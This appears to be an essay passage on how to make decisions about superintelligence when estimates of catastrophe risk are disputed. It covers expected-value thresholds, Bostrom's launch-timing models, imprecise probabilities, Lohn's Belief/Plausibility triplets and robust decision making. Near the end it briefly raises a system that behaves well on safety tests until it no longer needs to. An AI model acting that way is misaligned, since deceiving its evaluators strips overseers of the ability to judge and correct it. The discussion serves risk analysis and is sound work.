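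A speaker could tell her listeners what they need to know in a few sentences: "If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, I expect it to kill everyone. I am 97 percent sure I understand why. If I am wrong about that, I would still put the chance that it kills everyone at 10 percent. Much of my confidence comes from years of failed attempts that you cannot check, so you should probably be less sure than I am."

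According to Harms, Yudkowsky avoids giving probabilities of doom partly because his estimates have been extremely unstable and he doesn't know how to calibrate them. But listeners would want to know that too. A Bayesian who is 99 percent sure of something can give at most a 2 percent chance to her credence ever falling to 50 percent. If she thinks such a fall is more likely than that, she isn't 99 percent sure. Yudkowsky may not be in this position, because a person's overall estimate of doom can change a lot when she changes her mind about whether people will build superintelligence, while her confidence in the title's claim stays the same. Someone who hears only the title cannot know which of these estimates has been unstable.

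## How should one decide when the probabilities are disputed?

People often don't need to agree on the probability of catastrophe to agree on what to do about it. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L and has a probability p, and that some measure would cost c and remove a share r of the risk. The measure is worth its cost if

p × r × L > c

which is the same as

p > (c / L) / r

If a safety testing programme would cost 1 percent as much as a catastrophe and remove 20 percent of the risk, it is worth paying for when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.01 / 0.2, or 5 percent. A person who puts the probability at 10 percent and a person who puts it at 99 percent should both pay for the programme, and a better estimate would not help either of them decide. But if a ban would cost 15 percent as much as a catastrophe and remove half the risk, it is worthwhile only when the probability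 is above 30 percent, so the first person should oppose it and the second should support it.

Near-certainty matters less to such decisions than one might expect. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 80 percent and someone who puts it at 99 percent disagree only about measures that become worthwhile between those figures. For example, a measure that halves the risk but does 45 percent as much harm as a catastrophe would is worthwhile only if the probability is above 90 percent.

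People also disagree about r. The person at 99 percent may expect a superintelligence to defeat almost any test, so that testing removes only 1 percent of the risk. For her, p × r is then 0.99 percent, just below the 1 percent cost of the tests. She would therefore reject tests that the person at 10 percent wants, although she is far more worried.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Whether and when to launch superintelligence depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out the best time to launch for people alive now. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and compares launching to risky surgery instead, because people will also die if superintelligence is never built, at the present rate of 170,000 a day.

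In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and gives everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living about another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x for the probability that it goes badly, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or if x is below about 97 percent. Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent is above this limit, and nearly every other published estimate is below it. The limit depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33 percent.

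Most people care more about the next few decades than about the year 3000. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3 percent a year, the limit falls to about 44 percent. He also considers the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with the 3 percent discount.

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 99% |
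|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | never launch | never launch |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | wait 29 years | wait 97 years |
| 10% | launch at once | wait 2.6 years | wait 11 years | wait 18 years |
| 50% | wait 7.5 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.9 years |

In each of the last three rows, people should wait to launch until the risk has fallen to about 37 percent if research removes 1 percent of the risk each year, 15 percent if it removes 10 percent, and 3 percent if it removes half. Faster research justifies waiting for a lower risk. Someone who puts the present risk at 50 percent and someone who puts it at 99 percent would therefore do better to argue about the speed of safety research than about the present risk. If research removes half the risk each year, the launch dates they favor differ by one year.

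The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper reckless, largely because it leaves out everyone who has not yet been born. Including them can change the answer. Someone who thinks humanity's long future would be 90 percent as good without superintelligence as with it should accept at most a 10 percent risk to launch it. Häggström also doubts that living people want what the model assumes. He expects that most of them would think it mad to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in exchange for a thousand years of life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss.

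Bostrom concedes that other considerations matter and that his models don't by themselves support any policy. In the version of the paper on his website, he calls it "clear" that people would live longer if somebody developed superintelligence reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong version he calls this only "plausible". If he had to give practical advice, he would suggest developing the capability quickly and then being ready to pause before full deployment, when researchers could study the actual system. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as exempting armies, driving the work into secret projects, or becoming a permanent ban.

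A pause can also be a waste of time. In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), pausing prevents the danger from more capable systems while it lasts, but the systems that already exist remain dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing in the meantime, a pause only adds risk. The model measures danger by a total hazard H, with

P(catastrophe) = 1 − e^(−H)

so a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is a hazard of 0.105 and a 99 percent chance is a hazard of 4.6. Suppose each month of waiting adds 0.002 to the hazard. Someone who expects a 10 percent chance of catastrophe once development resumes should want a pause only if research would cut that later hazard by at least 1.9 percent a month. For someone who expects 99 percent, a cut of 0.04 percent a month is enough. A pessimist can therefore reasonably support a pause even if she expects researchers to achieve very little.

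### A range instead of a number

Anyone who uses Bostrom's table has to choose a column. People who can't honestly choose one may prefer an imprecise probability, a range or set of probabilities rather than a single figure. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give an engineering example in which any of three components could have caused a failure. An expert on the first gives it a 30 percent chance of being responsible but knows nothing about the other two. A traditional analysis would split the remaining 70 percent equally and give each of them 35 percent, although she has no evidence for so precise a figure. With imprecise probabilities, she can say that the chance for each is between 0 and 70 percent.

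To act on a range of probabilities, one also needs a decision rule. Suppose an official thinks the probability of AI catastrophe could be anything from 1 to 50 percent and won't favour any figure in that range. She has four options and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 units. All the losses and effects in this example are invented.

| Option | Cost | Share of risk removed | Expected loss if the risk is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
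|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | none | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Require safeguards | 2 | 40% | 2.6 | 8 | 32 |
| Ban superintelligence | 20 | 90% | 20.1 | 21 | 25 |
| Ban it, but exempt armies | 15 | 30% | 15.7 | 22 | 50 |

She could choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss, a rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989. All four options do worst when the risk is 50 percent, and the full ban has the smallest expected loss at that risk, 25.

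The main objection to this rule is that the most alarming figure in the range alone determines the decision. If the official's range stopped at 30 percent, the worst expected loss would be 20 for safeguards and 23 for the ban, so she would choose safeguards. Whether she bans superintelligence therefore depends on whether she considers 50 percent at least barely possible, which is the kind of question she was trying to avoid. The rule also doesn't always favor caution about AI. If she accepted Bostrom's account of the benefits, her worst case for a ban might be that it needlessly left billions of people to die of old age.

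The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if no probability in the range makes it the best choice. Carrying on is best if the risk is below 5 percent, safeguards are best between 5 and 36 percent, and the full ban is best above that. The ban that exempts armies is never best, so the official should drop it, but she may choose any of the other three.

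This rule leaves her without an answer to the question people argue about, and it can also let her choose badly over time. In a weather version of an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, one bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and another wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. The rule lets someone who puts the chance of rain between 10 and 80 percent refuse both, because each loses money on average at some probability in that range. But anyone who took both would gain $5 whatever the weather. In the same way, the official could refuse to require safeguards this year because the risk might be 1 percent, then impose a ban next year because it might be 50 percent, without having learnt anything in between. She can avoid this by planning the two years together, but the rule doesn't require her to.

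### Belief and Plausibility

An official could also ask experts how much of their estimate rests on evidence, as Andrew Lohn (2026) recommends in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance.

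Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die. A man has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. He knows that one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to the extent of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two faces are certainly blank, so at most 4/6 could have stars, which Lohn calls Plausibility. If somebody insists on a probability, the man might go by the faces he has seen and say 1/3.

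Belief in a claim and Belief in its opposite need not add up to 1. If a witness who is 80 percent reliable accuses a colonel of murder, her testimony gives the jury a Belief of 80 percent in his guilt. It does not give them a Belief of 20 percent in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man.

Lohn writes an expert's opinion as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is her certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is her certainty that there won't, and I is her ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates probability as

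p = C / (C + N)

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability if ignorance counts half each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |

Two experts who both say 25 percent may therefore mean different things. One may know everything relevant and think a catastrophe unlikely, while the other knows almost nothing and bases her figure on very little evidence. People can also disagree about the probability while having the same Belief. The sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave 0.1 and 25 percent, and Lohn notes that the triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would produce those figures respectively. If those were their triplets, the groups would agree about the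 evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Nobody asked them for triplets, so this is only a possibility.

Under the same formula, a very high probability can rest on very little evidence. Someone whose triplet is [0.0099, 0.0001, 0.99] would report a 99 percent chance of catastrophe with a Belief of less than 1 percent. An official would discover this by asking, as Lohn recommends, how strong the evidence is on each side.

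But the formula is a questionable way to get a probability. It leaves out ignorance, so it turns [0.001, 0, 0.999] into a 100 percent chance of catastrophe. Another standard method divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, as in the last column of the table, and gives the second 25 percent expert a probability of nearly 50 percent. The triplets are therefore more useful for describing evidence than for calculating a P(doom).

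### When experts conflict

Combining several experts' triplets causes more trouble. Lohn takes two imaginary experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, neither has any evidence against catastrophe, and their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32 percent. If the rest is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their figures gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on safety and 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to total 1, which gives a Belief of 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2 percent. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3 percent and Plausibility is 32 percent.

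Dempster's rule can produce absurd results when experts strongly disagree. In a case devised by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99 percent sure that it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1 percent. According to *Zadeh Example*, a guide to some statistical software, Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor ruled out, even though both thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule would give the tumour a Belief of 0.01 percent and assign nearly everything else to ignorance.

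The doctors are partly to blame for this, because each gave the other's diagnosis no chance. If each had moved one percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to ignorance, Dempster's rule would have given a Belief of 49 percent each to meningitis and concussion, and 1.5 percent to a tumour. Such a large change from a small admission of ignorance is a good reason for experts on AI to avoid claims of certainty, and also a reason to distrust a rule so sensitive to them.

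Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, but most people with views on AI catastrophe have read the same essays. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging. He applies Dempster's rule and logarithmic pooling to his two experts after discounting each as 30 percent reliable, which gives the triplets [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 7.8 percent, which is higher than either expert's discounted Belief, while logarithmic pooling gives 5.2 percent, which is between them.

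Lohn admits that the choice of rule can lead to strange and varied results, and that experts have had more practice at estimating probabilities than at estimating Belief. His method also doesn't settle what an official should do. If she treated Plausibility as the probability to prepare for, she would have to prepare for everything that nobody has refuted. That might include both an AI catastrophe and a tyranny set up to enforce a ban on AI.

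### Testing plans against many futures

Robust decision making starts with plans instead of probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) for cases of deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. An analyst uses a computer to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, finds the conditions under which it fails, revises it to cope with them, and tests it again. People then choose among the remaining plans, knowing what each one is vulnerable to.

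Lempert and his colleagues used the method with a water agency in southern California that didn't know how climate change would affect its supply. The agency's existing plan did badly when three things happened together: less rain fell, imported supplies shrank by more than expected, and less water soaked into the ground. Its managers didn't have to agree on a climate forecast before comparing that plan with others that saved more water straight away, or that did so only if supplies began to run short.

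The table shows how a very small version might look for AI, with four futures instead of thousands. In the first, present methods produce a harmless superintelligence. In the second, they produce a deadly one after obvious warnings, and in the third, a deadly one without warning. In the fourth, careful developers working openly could make superintelligence fairly safe, but secret projects could not. The figures are invented losses, again with 100 for a catastrophe.

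| Plan | Harmless | Deadly, with warnings | Deadly, without warnings | Deadly only if built in secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Ban now | 20 | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| Prepare to halt if agreed warnings appear | 3 | 25 | 100 | 10 |
| Ban now, with inspections | 25 | 25 | 25 | 40 |

Analysts often compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in some future than the best plan for that future. Carrying on has a regret of 80 in both middle columns. The simple ban has a regret of 80 in the last column because it drives the work into secret projects. Preparing to halt has the same regret if no warning appears. After seeing this, an analyst might add inspections to the ban, making it more expensive but reducing its largest regret to 30.

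This does not prove that a ban with inspections is best. It is the worst of the four plans if superintelligence is harmless, and people may reasonably object to giving up 25 to guard against something they don't expect. If they think superintelligence built with present methods is either harmless or deadly without warning, the inspected ban is better than preparing to halt only if the deadly future is more than 23 percent likely. If they think the main alternative is the future in which secret projects are the danger, the threshold is 29 percent. They can now argue about whether the probability is above or below those figures, without having to agree on an exact one.

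An analyst can use a systems argument in this kind of analysis without assigning it a probability. The third column is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, and she needs to know only what would happen to each plan if they were right. Landry's theory could supply another column, in which control over autonomous machinery slowly decays over centuries. Preparing to halt would probably do badly there, because no single event would be alarming enough to count as the agreed warning. The argument does have to be fairly specific. If it says only that AI is a complex system and that complex systems fail, the analyst can't fill in a column.

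People who dispute the probabilities may also disagree about which futures to consider, because their frameworks interpret evidence differently. Readers can also reintroduce probabilities without noticing. If an analyst reports that a plan fails in 60 percent of her futures, they may take that for a 60 percent chance of failure, although the figure depends on which futures she chose to include. Anyone can also improve a plan's ranking by inventing futures in which competing plans end in disaster.

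Plans that respond to evidence tend to do well in such comparisons, and Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in a model with probabilities. In that model, the risk from a new system is unknown. It could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely, so it averages 50 percent. Developers can test the system repeatedly, and a system with a 20 percent risk fails a test 20 percent of the time. Passing the first test would lower the average risk to about 20 percent, and failing it would raise the average to about 80. The best policy is therefore to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. However, the model assumes that dangerous systems usually fail their tests. A system that behaves well until it no longer needs to would pass them, and Yudkowsky would say that those are the systems to worry about.

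### "We cannot know, so it will be fine"

Some people conclude from deep uncertainty that there is no need to worry. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody could foresee the consequences of AI, just as nobody had foreseen those of fire or the printing press. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other particular future, and concluded that "we should take the plunge". In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten describes the fallacy as moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine".

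Alexander tries three ways of turning Cowen's view into an argument. First, Cowen might mean that inventions almost never kill everyone, so the probability should start very low. Alexander answers that other comparisons give the opposite result. By his count, more intelligent species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times in human evolution, and the predecessors died out every time. Second, Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. Alexander asks readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. They could think of dozens of reasons for its visit, but thinking of more wouldn't make it less likely to be hostile. Third, Cowen might mean that people should ignore a danger until somebody proves it. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between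 people, before anyone had done the studies.

These replies don't address Cowen's better argument, which is that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt, so people who keep arguing about the future tend to talk themselves into pessimism. If he is right, the number of convincing stories about doom is weak evidence for it. But that doesn't show that the risk is low. Someone who accepts the assumed cost and effect of the safety tests described at the start of this section, but refuses to pay for them, is acting as if the risk were below 5 percent. The claim that nobody can know the risk doesn't justify that assumption.

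Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is no better founded. He says that someone who has no idea whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" should put the probability at 50 percent. But someone equally ignorant about whether bloxors are red, blue or green can't give each colour 50 percent, since the total would be 150 percent. In Lohn's terms, that person's triplet for each colour is [0, 0, 1], which doesn't single out any probability. Alexander doesn't apply the rule to AI. He puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent after long thought, and he complains that Cowen gives no figure that anyone could question.

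### A small chance of enormous stakes

One can also make the opposite mistake of basing a decision entirely on a tiny probability because the stakes are so large. The philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter-Chappell have debated this in relation to longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a very high priority. The case for longtermism often relies on the hypothesis that humanity is in a "time of perils", an unusually dangerous period after which the risk of extinction will fall and stay low for perhaps a million years or more. If that is true, surviving this century is enormously valuable.

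Thorstad had called the arguments for this hypothesis inconclusive. Chappell replied that they don't have to be conclusive. Even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, he said, whatever the other 99 percent of possibilities imply, unless some equally large possibility cancels them out. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent, made a similar calculation. A 0.01 percent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people gives an expected number of 10⁴⁸, so cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would save 10²⁸ lives in expectation.

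In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, published in December 2025, Thorstad calls this "the nontrivial probability gambit" and says it replaces evidence with an invented number. He offers a rival hypothesis, in which a dictator named Carol tortures every living being for a very long time. Someone who gave this a 1 percent chance could use it to justify nearly anything. People can invent endless stories like this, but at most a hundred incompatible ones can each have a probability of 1 percent. Most must therefore be far less likely, and anyone who claims 1 percent for a particular story has to justify giving it so high a probability.

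Thorstad adds that each use of the gambit lowers the expected value. Suppose the 10²⁸ lives also depended on twelve further assumptions, each with a 1 percent chance of being true given the ones before it. The probability that all twelve are true would be 10⁻²⁴, which reduces the expected number of lives saved to 10,000. That is still large, but other ways of spending the same money might well save more.

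Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him, and that he had used 1 percent only to illustrate how expected value works. He considers Carol far less credible than the time of perils, and notes that he had already made an exception for possibilities that cancel out. He also points out that the paper he was criticising had called the hypothesis inconclusive, which does not show that its probability is negligible. Chappell is right about that, though Thorstad is also right that we shouldn't give a claim a probability of 1 percent just because nobody has disproved it. Another commenter suggested that the two really disagree about how likely the time of perils is. This commenter would probably side with Chappell if Thorstad's figure was below about one in 10,000.

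Thorstad's objection matters less for AI when the decision doesn't depend on the far future. The 5 percent threshold for safety testing comes only from the cost of the tests and the share of the risk they remove, so it doesn't depend on there being 10⁵² future people. People who pay for tests because they put the risk at 10 percent are not acting on a tiny probability, though they still have to explain why they chose 10 percent.

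His objection is much stronger against someone who argues for a permanent worldwide ban because the future could be vast and nobody can rule out a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. An opponent could reply that nobody can rule out a one-in-a-million chance that the ban itself would ruin that future, by leading to a lasting tyranny or by preventing the AI that would have averted some other disaster. Assuming a larger future raises the stakes equally on both sides, so they have to argue about which disaster is more likely.
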